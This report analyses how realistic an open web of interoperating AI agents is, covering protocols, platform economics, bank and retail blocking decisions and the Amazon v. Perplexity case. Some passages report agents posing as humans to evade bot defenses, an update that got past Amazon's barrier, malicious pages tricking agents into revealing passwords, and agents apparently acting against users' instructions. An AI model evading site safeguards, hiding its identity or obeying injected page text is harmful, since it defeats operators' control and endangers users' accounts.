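# How realistic an open, decentralized web of interoperating AI agents is

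## What an open web of agents would consist of

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for someone, using tools and online services. For example, agents search shops, compare hotels, fill in forms and report what they find. An open web of agents is a proposed network where agents belonging to different people and businesses could deal with one another. Anyone could join by following public rules, much as anyone can put up a website today. Parts of this network already exist, as do parts of the main alternative, in which agents meet inside systems run by a few companies and each company decides who takes part in its own system.

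An assistant agent acts for a person or a buyer. A business or other provider runs a service agent to deal with assistant agents. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius et al., 2025) uses the same terms and compares assistant agents to web browsers and service agents to websites. All ten authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft has a stake in how the web of agents develops.

Agents are interoperable if they can exchange messages and complete tasks with agents or services that others built. *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems* (Sharma, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a major airline that builds an excellent booking agent, with live seat selection, on one protocol (a set of rules for the form and order of messages). Travelers whose assistants run on a different protocol cannot use it. Sharma and colleagues compared eight prominent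 schemes for connecting agents and found that none worked with any of the others.

Networks of interoperating agents can differ in who may join and who controls them. Anyone can join an open network by following a public protocol, without a company's permission. In a decentralized network, no single party can exclude members, set terms for everyone or shut the network down. A platform-mediated network runs through a company that admits members, ranks them and sets the terms.

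A closed network can run on an open protocol. Anyone may read the specification of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents, and write software that follows it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps on that system. Both ends of that exchange are on Huawei's own platform. Meta's service agents are more plainly closed. Rothschild and colleagues note that in March 2025 Meta gave businesses free agents for their Facebook and Instagram pages, which only users of those platforms can reach.

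### Seven layers

Since a network can be open in one respect and closed in another, it helps to ask the question separately at each layer.

| Layer | What it supplies | Open when | Platform-mediated when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and hosting | The AI model behind an agent and the computers it runs on | Owners can choose, swap or run these themselves | One company supplies assistant, model and servers as a package |
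| Messaging protocol | The form in which agents exchange requests and results | Anyone may implement a public specification | A company sets its own interface and can change it |
| Identity | A way to tell which agent is calling and whom it acts for | Owners can create identifiers that anyone can check | Agents need an account with the platform |
| Directory | A list or index in which agents find agents, tools or services | Several indexes compete and anyone can get a listing | The platform keeps the only list and ranks it |
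| Access to services | The ability to use a shop's or an airline's functions | Any agent that keeps to public terms gets in | Only approved partners get in |
| Payment | A way to pay, and to show what the user authorized | Buyer and seller can use any service both accept | Money moves through the platform's checkout |
| Power to halt | Places where someone can stop an agent | Many parties can each stop only their own part | One party can stop everything |

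The layers depend on one another. A hotel's agent may have a checkable identity and use standard messages but still get no guests, because it isn't listed in the one directory that assistants consult. A shop may accept requests from every agent and gain little, because the company behind the most popular assistant steers buyers elsewhere.

### The protocols and who governs them

The protocols that come up most often in this debate do different jobs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. A2A, which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and send it tasks.

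The Agentic AI Foundation now governs both MCP and A2A. The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, announced it in December 2025 with MCP among its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A moved there in August 2026. By October the foundation governed ten projects, including contributions from Alibaba, Anthropic, Hugging Face and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). IBM had also reduced the fragmentation that worried Sharma and colleagues by merging its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025.

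The foundation argues that the coalition of more than 150 organizations behind A2A, which includes direct competitors, will hold only if no participant controls it. This is a decent reason to think no company will quietly rewrite A2A to suit itself. But the foundation governs only specifications and code, and the companies that run agents and platforms decide which agents get a listing, a customer or a payment.

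WebMCP lets a website offer its functions, such as a room search, as tools that a visiting agent can call directly, so the agent need not guess what each button does. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* is still a draft, with editors from Microsoft and Google. The group works under the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, but WebMCP is neither a W3C standard nor on the track to become one. W3C's *20 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026) record that the consortium's architecture reviewers had not yet given their opinion in late August. Nabors (2026), in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents*, reports a public trial in Chrome and support in ChatGPT's built-in browser, while Microsoft has left the feature off by default in Edge.

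The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) has the most ambitious goals for decentralization. In *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025) want any two agents to be able to verify each other and talk privately without a central authority, and they hope to move the internet away from closed platforms. An open-source community develops ANP, and W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group* publishes the white paper with a notice that W3C's hosting of the group implies no endorsement. The design is still changing. In August, Chang (2026) told the group's mailing list that its latest meeting had discussed which identification methods ANP should support.

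### What agents can do and what they may do

Rothschild and colleagues build their paper on a distinction between unscripted and unrestricted interaction. Interaction is unscripted when two agents can work out a request that neither maker planned for. Their example is catering, which is highly customizable, yet a caterer's website often has only a basic contact form, and a person has to follow up on anything unusual. An assistant agent and a caterer's agent could settle those details between themselves in ordinary language. Interaction is unrestricted when agents are also free to deal with whomever they like. Better language models and protocols make interaction unscripted, but whether it is also unrestricted depends on market structure and governance, not on better models.

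The paper draws two scenarios from this. In "agentic walled gardens," a few firms offer free assistants and limit which agents they can deal with, as app stores limit which apps a phone can install. The firms could filter out fraudulent service agents, run ratings and insure users against an agent's mistakes. They could also extract large profits, and people might end up with separate assistants for work and home that cannot coordinate. In a "web of agents," consumers and businesses fully own and manage their agents, and any agent can join and transact with any other. That requires standards agreed on by companies and governments, and working mechanisms for discovery, trust and security.

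According to the paper, a web of agents would not abolish intermediaries. Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable are useful partly because they standardize how buyers and sellers communicate, and flexible agents would make that service less valuable. But platforms also help people find things, vet sellers and settle disputes. The paper even allows for a web of agents with "dominant discovery layers," where businesses pay for a better position. Such a network would be open at the messaging layer, but its directory layer would have something close to a gatekeeper, a party whose permission others need in practice.

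In *RFC 9518*, Nottingham (2023) explains why this sort of mixture is common. The document appears in the same series as the internet's technical standards, but it gives only its author's views. Nottingham calls an internet function centralized when one entity, or a small group, can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" its operation or use. This definition covers more than control by a single party. Suppose three companies ran nearly all assistants and none could shut out the others' users. No one company would control the network, but it could still count as centralized in Nottingham's sense if the three together controlled access to customers.

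Nottingham's main claim is that decentralized standards may be necessary to keep control from concentrating but are not sufficient, because concentration often has economic or legal causes that a standards body can't control. Adoption is also voluntary, so an operator can use an open protocol and still refuse to connect with anyone else, as large chat services did. Efforts to decentralize one function often shift control to another, such as governance or deployment.

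Sharma and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that interoperability lets anyone publish agents that others can find and use without any authority's permission. They are right that this requires a shared protocol, and Nottingham largely agrees. But a protocol alone is not enough. Nottingham points out that two parties who want to talk usually need a third at some point to find each other, and that third party gains some power over both.

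### One trip, three arrangements

Suppose a researcher in Toronto has to attend a three-day conference in Lisbon and needs a flight, a hotel within walking distance of the venue, and a restaurant table for six on the second evening.

In the simplest arrangement, one company's assistant books everything with the company's partners. Expedia's Romie, which builds itineraries of flights, hotels and restaurants from a customer's emails and group chats, is an early product of a similar kind. The company knows who the researcher is, has vetted the hotels and takes the payment, so the researcher can complain to it if a room turns out not to exist. But a guesthouse beside the venue will not appear if it never signed up with the company, and the researcher cannot easily tell whether the top hotel suits the trip best or paid the most.

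An assistant that operates ordinary websites can find the guesthouse, open its booking page in a browser, read it and click through it. Neither the guesthouse nor the airline has to build an agent. Salkever (2026), in *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface*, observes that this works remarkably well until a button moves or a label changes. The assistant can also request only what the form has a field for, so it may be unable to book for a party of six with one late arrival. Site owners may block it altogether. On sites that adopt WebMCP, the assistant would no longer have to guess how the page works, but Nabors notes that WebMCP's tools exist only while a page is open. The assistant would therefore still have to find the guesthouse first, most likely through a search engine.

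With independent agents, the researcher's assistant looks for the service agents of airlines, guesthouses and restaurants and deals with them directly. ANP shows how this could go:

1. Each business publishes a description of its agent at a standard address on its own web domain, where search engines or local registries can index it.
2. The assistant sends the guesthouse's agent a signed request that contains the assistant's identifier.
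3. The guesthouse's agent fetches the public document behind that identifier, checks the signature against the key in it and returns a token that is valid for a limited time.
4. The assistant attaches the token to its later messages, and the two agents discuss dates and prices.

If the agents share no message format, ANP lets them propose one in ordinary language, generate code to handle it and test the code together. Chang and colleagues concede that this takes time and would cost a great deal if agents did it for every conversation, so they suggest that agents save the results.

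Even this arrangement has central parts. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) explains that ANP's recommended identifiers rest on web domains, which keeps deployment costs low. Domain names depend on the Domain Name System, whose single global root Nottingham describes as essentially centralized, though beneficially so. If assistants find agents through a search engine, its operator influences which guesthouses they find. A valid signature shows that the guesthouse's agent holds a certain key, but not that the guesthouse exists.

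Suppose the organizers then move the conference by a day. The single company holds all three bookings and can change them together, on the terms it has set. The assistant that operates websites has to return to three sites with three cancellation policies. The independent agents might settle the change among themselves in a minute, perhaps with a trade that no web form would allow. But if the guesthouse's agent refuses, no one can overrule it unless both sides agreed on an arbiter beforehand.

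### Where use stands

Most measured use looks like an assistant operating websites. In *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era*, Le Hegaret (2026), W3C's strategy chief, recalls that a year earlier people commonly expected agents to bypass the browser and use MCP servers and other programming interfaces. Le Hegaret now thinks MCP endpoints are unlikely ever to match websites in number. Browsers already handle login, discovery and the isolation of one site from another, and they let a person step in. W3C works on the web, so it could be expected to favor this view, but every major AI platform now offers a browser or a way to use one.

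The traffic figures in Le Hegaret's paper come from vendors that each measure a different slice of traffic on their own networks. Le Hegaret warns that the figures are not directly comparable and underrepresent Asia-Pacific adoption. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, found that visits by people fell below half of its total for the first time in 2026. The rest includes crawlers of every kind, so it is a poor measure of agents that shop or book. On the network of DataDome, a security company, AI made up 1.7% of all requests in June 2026, up 82% in a year. Ruishu, a Chinese security provider, put agent-driven traffic alone at 8–12%. The growth in AI traffic is easier to believe than any one estimate of its level. Cloudflare's count of daily requests from AI agents rose more than eighteenfold in the year to September.

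Few of these visits reach the payment stage. HUMAN Security, another vendor, found that 79% of agent visits in June landed on product and search pages and 2.3% on checkout and payment pages. The remaining visits were not necessarily failures. Le Hegaret gives no matching figure for human visitors, who also look at far more than they buy. If a user takes over from the assistant to pay, the agent's visits won't include the checkout page, and purchases that agents make through a direct connection to a seller's systems might not show up as page visits at all. Still, the figures are consistent with agents mostly browsing while people, for now, make most of the purchases.

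About 92% of the agent traffic that HUMAN measured in June came from three companies. Perplexity's Comet browser accounted for 47.6%, OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent together for 23.5%, and Anthropic's Claude for 20.8%. OpenAI has since retired Atlas and folded it into ChatGPT, so the ranking by product is out of date. As long as these companies' agents identify themselves, a shop owner can decide company by company which to let in, instead of judging thousands of strangers' agents one at a time.

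## Why platforms admit some agents and block others

Platforms decide whether to admit an agent partly for safety reasons and partly for financial ones. The financial reasons depend on how two-sided platforms work. A two-sided platform brings together two groups that want to deal with each other, as Amazon does with shoppers and sellers, or OpenTable with diners and restaurants. The platform becomes more useful to each group as the other grows, which economists call a network effect. On Amazon, more shoppers attract more sellers, and the wider selection attracts more shoppers.

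In *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, Rochet and Tirole (2003) argue that a platform in a two-sided market has to attract both sides while still making money overall. Many platforms charge one side nothing. On Amazon, for example, shoppers search for free, while sellers pay referral fees and buy advertising to appear higher on the page. This arrangement works as long as people look at the page.

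An agent can place an order without the shopper ever seeing the page. It can skip the sponsored products at the top of the list, and it won't add a case to a phone order unless its owner asked for one. The platform also learns less about the shopper. A person's searches and abandoned baskets show what they nearly bought, but an agent may compare products elsewhere and arrive with its choice made. In the long run, the platform's biggest loss may be its direct relationship with customers, since someone who always asks an assistant for running shoes has no reason to open the shop's app.

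Rothschild and colleagues warned that agents that imitate human visitors could conflict with businesses that depend on advertising. They also expect good human feedback to become scarcer than attention, and a buyer who never visits a shop may never leave a review there.

### A model of the choice

Suppose a person's order earns a platform $6 in commission and $4 in advertising, while an agent's order earns only the $6. If the platform blocks agents, a share *s* of the agents' users order on the platform themselves, and the rest buy elsewhere or not at all. For each order that an agent would have placed, blocking earns 10*s* dollars on average and admitting earns $6. Blocking therefore earns more when *s* is above 0.6.

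The platform could also charge the assistant's maker an access fee of *f* dollars per order. Admitting the assistant then earns the platform 6 + *f* dollars, and blocking it earns more only when *s* is above (6 + *f*)/10.

| Share who return in person (*s*) | Blocking earns | Admitting earns, no fee | Admitting earns, $2 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $9 | $6 | $8 |
| 0.7 | $7 | $6 | $8 |
| 0.2 | $2 | $6 | $8 |

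Without a fee, the platform blocks at 0.9 and 0.7 and admits at 0.2. The $2 fee changes the decision at 0.7 but not at 0.9, where the fee would have to exceed $3. At 0.2, the platform could instead pay the assistant's maker up to $4 an order and still come out ahead. Many merchants seem to expect to make such payments. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), 80% of merchants in one of its surveys expected to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents.

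Agents can also cost a platform money through fraud, mistaken orders or heavy traffic. If each agent order carries an expected loss of $2, admitting agents without a fee earns only $4, and blocking them is more profitable once *s* exceeds 0.4. Security and commercial concerns are therefore both reasons to block, and an outsider who sees only the block cannot tell which one caused it.

The share of customers who return in person when a shop blocks agents also depends on what rivals do. Suppose two shops sell the same things, and each has 100 customers who shop through agents and order once. Each shop earns $10 on an order placed in person and $6 on one placed by an agent. If both block agents, 90 of each shop's customers return in person and each shop earns $900. If only one blocks them, 80 of its customers let their agents buy from the other shop. The blocking shop then earns $200 on its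 20 remaining orders, and the open shop earns $1,080 on 180 orders. If both admit agents, each earns $600. Each shop therefore earns more by admitting agents, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both blocked them.

A shop much larger than its rival can earn more by blocking agents. Suppose it has 1,000 such customers to the rival's 100, and 900 of its customers return in person whatever the rival does, perhaps because they have already paid for a year of fast delivery. The large shop earns $9,000 if it stays closed to agents. If it opens, it earns $6,000 from its own customers and at most $600 from the rival's. The small rival still gains by opening, since it can pick up some of the customers the large shop loses. On these assumptions, the market leader blocks agents and its challengers admit them.

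The model leaves out everything after the order. A platform that blocks agents today may be protecting years of future visits, which could be worth far more than $4. Nobody outside the platforms knows *s*, but a platform could estimate it by blocking agents for a random group of customers and counting how many came back.

### The decisions of autumn 2026

Amazon's dispute with Meta is the clearest case of a market leader shutting agents out. Meta announced Muse, a personal agent, on September 8, 2026. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). It has its own web browser, asks the user before spending money and pays with a new card for each transaction (PPC Land, *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only*).

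Amazon asked Meta to keep its AI agent, Muse, off Amazon's site, and Meta refused. Kitson (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent* that Amazon then began telling Muse's users that access by an unauthorized agent violates terms they have agreed to. Amazon has also fought with Perplexity over whether the law supports such a ban.

*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for the block. The complaint about transparency has some weight, because a shop can't easily set rules for an agent it can't identify. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers it wants to keep out, but *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Muse had no name of its own for Amazon to list.

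Still, Amazon has a clear commercial motive. It runs its own AI agents and, as Kitson notes, lets no outside agent shop in its store. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands sell through AI agents, said in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) that Amazon wants to be the internet's "front door" and would fight for that position for quite a while. Kitson expects the block to have little effect on Amazon's total sales, because few people shop through agents yet. That small effect doesn't show that Amazon's *s* is high. If agents placed a tenth of all orders, the same share of returning customers would matter much more.

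Amazon is also feuding with companies other than Meta. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a report from The Verge, mentions users who could not get xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots or an agent from the company Instinct to work on Amazon.

According to The Verge's report, Yelp, which publishes reviews and takes restaurant reservations, admits only agents that pay for its data licensing program. MediaPost's *OpenAI Licenses Content From Yelp, Looks To Be Building Ad Network* (2026) reports that OpenAI had licensed Yelp's content by July. A few weeks later, ChatGPT users could book a table or join a waitlist through Yelp without leaving their chat, as PYMNTS's *Yelp Lets Users Book Tables From Within ChatGPT* (2026) reports. Yelp thus behaves much like the platform in the middle row of the table, where a fee decides whether an agent gets in. In *Websites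 are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (2026), the adviser Mark Neely suggests that Yelp's demand may be a matter of price, so that the right fee would get an agent admitted. But Neely thinks the blocks could equally be the start of a lasting split between sites that accept agents and sites that don't, and that nobody yet knows which.

Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have let Muse shop on their sites through partnerships with Meta, according to The Verge. They compete with Amazon for online orders, so they can hope to win customers whose agents Amazon blocks. Shopify, whose software runs many merchants' online stores, has opened those stores to agents. It earns most of its money from merchants' subscriptions and payments, so it has little advertising revenue to lose when an agent replaces a human shopper. If the $4 in the model falls to zero, blocking earns 6*s*, which can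 never exceed 6.

These partnerships are not an open network. A new assistant from an unknown company would have to negotiate with Walmart and Gap one at a time, and each could say no. Shopify's decision goes further because it opened many stores with a single change.

### Security, commerce and accidents

The banks have a stronger security case than the shops. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said in October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the industry was worried about third-party agents that major US banks were finding inside customer accounts. The agents had generally got in because a customer had handed over a username and password. One executive said their bank struggled to tell agents apart or to know whether a customer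 had authorized them.

Mills's unnamed sources also described agents that seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Morgan Stanley, which blocks third-party agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. An agent's mistake can be harder to undo in banking than in shopping, because a customer can return the wrong shoes but may not recover money transferred to the wrong account.

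Banks also have commercial reasons to block agents. They profit from money that customers leave in accounts paying little interest, and an agent could move that money to a better account. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that banks could lose as much as $170 billion in profit if they failed to adapt, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, says it blocks agents to keep "control over authentication and the experience," according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Authentication is a matter of security, while control over the experience is at least partly commercial. Banks also lose little by blocking agents at present, because few people will change banks just because their assistant can't log in.

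Mills reports that most banks already let agents view account data without acting on it, or are moving that way. They give similar access to budgeting apps such as Quicken. Read-only access fits the security explanation well because it keeps agents from losing customers' money. It also tends to keep idle deposits where they are, although an agent could still tell its owner what those deposits would earn elsewhere. The security explanation will be easier to test once banks can reliably check whom an agent acts for and what that person has authorized, because a bank worried only about security would then have much less reason to refuse every transfer.

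Schwab, like Fidelity, has also restricted financial technology companies that log in with customers' passwords, according to EMARKETER's *Schwab, Fidelity, JPMorgan continue the data access crackdown*. This somewhat supports the security explanation, because sharing a password is risky whether or not AI is involved. But some of those companies also compete with banks and brokerages for customers.

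The conditions a platform sets for admitting agents help explain why it blocks others. Yelp wants payment. Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and PYMNTS reports that the retailer is discussing with Meta how Muse should do this. A shop that asks only for identification is probably worried about security, or at least willing to give up some advertising to make the sale. Meta is working on a protocol to meet such demands.

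Other site operators worry about the traffic agents create. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refreshes a page 500 times a minute to be first in line for a new product. Thousands of agents doing this at once could crash the site. They would also crowd out shoppers who click by hand, so the operator has a reason to limit even agents that identify themselves honestly and pay for what they order.

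Some sites block agents unintentionally. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, explains that a site may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Neely adds that stricter defenses could also mean everyone else has to prove they are human more often. According to The Verge, users found that their agents no longer worked on Cars.com and Amtrak. These companies might have quietly blocked the agents, but a stricter anti-bot setting would look the same to a user. If such a setting is the cause and few of those users come back in person, the company is losing sales because of a block it didn't intend.

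A business may also not be ready for agents. In another survey that PYMNTS cites, only 15% of merchants had product data that agents could read. The Verge reports that Delta Air Lines prevents agents from booking tickets, but it is less clear whether the airline turns them away or just hasn't built a connection for them. The reason matters for predicting whether Delta will admit agents later, because building a connection is a technical project, while ending a refusal would require Delta to reverse a policy.

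### What buyers get from a platform

A platform that excludes agents to protect its income may still help buyers. In the Lisbon guesthouse example, a platform can combine the ratings of thousands of guests, while the researcher's own agent may know of a single stay. The platform can also accept reviews only from people who booked, which makes fake reviews more expensive.

Screening also saves buyers money. Suppose one in fifty unvetted sellers takes the payment and sends nothing. The buyer loses $2 on average on a $100 order, so a platform that caught every such seller would save the buyer about that much, plus some trouble. If the platform takes a $6 commission on the order, screening accounts for a third of it. Refunds and insurance may account for the other $4, or the platform may be able to charge it only because sellers have nowhere else to find customers.

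Platforms can add safeguards for customers who use agents. PYMNTS reports that Walmart planned to introduce a feature called Agent Profiles in November. Customers would set a spending limit for their agent, from $50 to $200, or require their own approval for each order. The agent would never see the customer's card details. Walmart could enforce the limit even if the agent malfunctioned, because orders would go through Walmart's own checkout.

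Platforms also have a fair reason to block agents, or at least to charge them. Reviews and screening cost money, which platforms usually recover through advertising or sales commissions. An agent could read the reviews on one site and book directly with the restaurant, leaving the review site with the cost and none of the income. If enough agents did this, there would be fewer reviews for anyone to read. Yelp's license fee addresses this problem without shutting agents out altogether.

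But one company doesn't have to provide all of these services. A buyer could get ratings from one firm, insurance from another and the product directly from the seller. Rothschild and colleagues think agents could make switching between intermediaries so easy that fierce competition would cut the intermediaries' profits. That seems most plausible for services that are easy to compare, such as trip insurance. It seems less plausible for ratings, because a new service would start with few reviews and would have to catch up with one that has been collecting them for twenty years.

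### The assistant's maker as a second gatekeeper

An assistant's maker can influence *s*, even though it looks like a fact about shoppers in the model. When Amazon refuses Muse, Muse could suggest that the user open Amazon and order there. If it instead offered the same product from Walmart and asked for a single tap to confirm, far fewer users would return to Amazon. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend someone else*, warns businesses that agents they turn away will stop sending them customers. Ginzburg runs an AI company, so the warning may be self-interested, but the mechanism is plausible.

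The more customers an assistant can redirect, the more it can charge the shops that let it in. At *s* = 0.2, a shop would give up almost $4 of its $6 before it preferred to block the assistant. *Meta and Amazon launch two-pronged AI race* (Neerman, 2026) reports that Meta aims to put Muse directly between consumers and retailers. MediaPost reported in July that OpenAI did not run an advertising network but that some observers believed it was preparing one.

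Suppose a user asks an assistant for a blender that one shop sells for $50 and another for $52. If only the more expensive shop pays the assistant's maker a $3 commission, the maker earns $3 by sending the user there, and the user pays $2 more. The user may never find out, because they used an assistant to avoid comparing shops.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect "platform agents", controlled by the dominant internet companies or their challengers, to increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They propose instead "agent advocates", which users would control and which would protect users' freedom to choose. To make this possible, they call for wide public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting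 out competitors.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, but a loyal agent may have more trouble getting access to sites. A shop earns least from an agent that ignores advertising and always finds the cheapest seller. In the model, that agent's orders bring in at most $6, and the shop has no commission deal with the agent's maker to offset the loss. The proposal therefore depends heavily on regulating access, since public computing power and open standards would not by themselves make Amazon open its store. Independent agents could also make security harder for sites, at least at first. Home Depot can agree with Meta in one negotiation on how Muse identifies itself, but it could not negotiate separately over thousands of agents that individuals run for themselves.

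Someone also has to pay for an agent that is loyal to its user. A company that takes no commissions or advertising would probably have to charge users or rely on public money, and many people may prefer a free assistant that occasionally leads them to pay $2 more for a blender. Loyalty to one user can also harm sites and other shoppers, as when an agent refreshes a page 500 times a minute for its owner, so a duty of loyalty would need limits that protect them.

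The law could require an agent to be loyal to its user without changing who owns the agent. The AI AGENT Act of 2026, a US federal bill, would require companies that provide authorized agents to act in the user's best interest, limit how they make money from user data and keep real-time logs, according to the vendor OvationCXM. A rule like this could cover Muse as well as independent agents, so users could keep their current assistant. Enforcement would be difficult in cases like the blender, because the assistant's maker could point to faster delivery or a better returns policy at the more expensive shop. The logs would help if they recorded which offers the assistant had considered and what each seller was paying.

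## Whether agents can open closed services without permission

A platform's refusal to admit agents would matter much less if agents could use its services anyway. Marro and Torr (2025), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that agents make connections between digital services cheap and in effect unavoidable, even where one owner would rather stay closed. They call the result "universal interoperability." The machine-learning conference ICML lists the paper for 2026 as a position paper, a category for arguments more than for experiments. This argument has four steps:

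1. Agents can operate interfaces built for people, so a company can't keep software out just by offering no programming interface.
2. Agents can translate between data formats and write the code that links two systems.
3. Connecting two services therefore costs little and no longer requires both owners to cooperate.
4. People can then switch services or use several at once, so a dominant service loses some of its hold on them.

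### Objections at each step

The first step is the best supported. As Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), technical ability stopped being the main obstacle for agents in late 2025. But an agent that can use a checkout page still needs to get access to it. Websites try to detect and block automated visitors, and some agents pose as people. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which someone soon finds a way around each new defense. Marro and Torr themselves expect websites to respond with harsher measures.

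A platform can often fail to block disguised agents and still get most of what it wants, because people will only use agents they can rely on. Suppose each site lets a disguised agent through nine times out of ten. An assistant booking the Lisbon flight, room and table on three such sites would complete all three only about 73% of the time, and might leave the researcher with a flight and no room. A disguised agent also can't tell a shop such as Home Depot whom it acts for, so it gives up the access it could get by identifying itself.

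Translation between formats is useful, but its errors can be hard to notice. When a Lisbon guesthouse confirms a room for 04/05, it means May 4, but an assistant used to American dates could put April 5 in the researcher's calendar. Marro and Torr warn that agents can invent matches between fields or leave out important ones. They also say that agents cope better than older scripts with redesigned pages, but that a small change to a page could break a connection in ways that are hard to trace. An older script usually stopped when a button moved, so its owner knew to fix it, while an agent may carry on and press the wrong button.

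How much an agent saves over a conventional connection depends on how often someone uses the service. Suppose a conventional connection costs $20,000 to build, while an agent can work through the website for 10 cents an order. The agent is cheaper up to 200,000 orders. A charity that places 500 orders a year would never build the connection. Marro and Torr expect organizations like this, with small budgets or old computer systems, to benefit most. Agents can also write the code for a conventional connection, which lowers the building cost, but someone still has to check the code and keep it working.

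Some of the burdens fall on other people. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single query might generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would. The platforms have an incentive to give a high figure, but even a much smaller increase would matter to a small site. Users bear much of the security risk. A malicious page can trick an agent into revealing a password or doing something its owner never asked for, and a person who is only supervising the agent may be slow to notice.

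Making services easier to connect weakens lock-in only where people stayed because connecting was hard. An agent could copy someone's photos to a new social network, or post on both, but it can't give a rival store Amazon's warehouses or transfer the year of fast delivery that a customer has already paid for. Marro and Torr concede that lock-in may shift to the agent's maker. An assistant that knows a person's habits and handles all of their accounts could be harder to leave than any one of those services. Marro and Torr recommend open-source agents and logs of how an agent chooses between services.

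Another of their concessions weakens their argument more. Marro and Torr respond to the worry that platforms need to recover their costs by saying that agents should respect the same billing, rate limits and contracts as human developers. But Amazon's terms forbid unauthorized agents, so Amazon can stay closed to any agent that respects contracts. The argument works best for services whose owners don't object to agents but never built a connection for them, which probably describes most small businesses. Where the owner objects, much depends on what the law allows.

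### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main test of the law so far concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose assistant can find and buy products for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in the Amazon store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to Amazon's complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and Perplexity released an update within a day that got past it. In a letter of October 31, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity was hiding the agent's identity, and that Perplexity's terms claimed broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security.

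Amazon sued in federal court in California on November 4, 2025, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization.

A 2016 precedent seemed to favor Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had ruled for Facebook against a company called Power Ventures. The court held that a platform may revoke another company's access even when users have voluntarily shared their passwords, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). On March 9, 2026, the trial judge found that Amazon was likely to win regardless of what its customers had permitted, and issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit paused this temporary ban about a week later while it considered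 Perplexity's appeal, Law360 reported.

On August 4, a panel of three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. The decision depended on who accesses Amazon's computers when someone tells Comet to buy something. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser carries out the instructions, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

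The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read this to mean a person or a company, not software. They treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with its help. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI browser.

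An injunction also requires evidence of harm. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges found this harm abstract. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them either. On September 10, the full court refused Amazon's request to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

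The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws and assesses only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had ruled on agents under the CFAA before, and courts in other parts of the country may disagree. The judges left open whether a company would be liable if its agent had more autonomy or its servers dealt directly with the website.

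Meta's Muse may fall on the wrong side of that line because it browses from Meta's cloud, so the computer that contacts the shop belongs to Meta, not the user. Cooley expects agents that don't go through the user's own computer to face greater legal risk. Comet may therefore be lawful under the CFAA while Muse is not, even though a shopper would hardly notice the difference between them.

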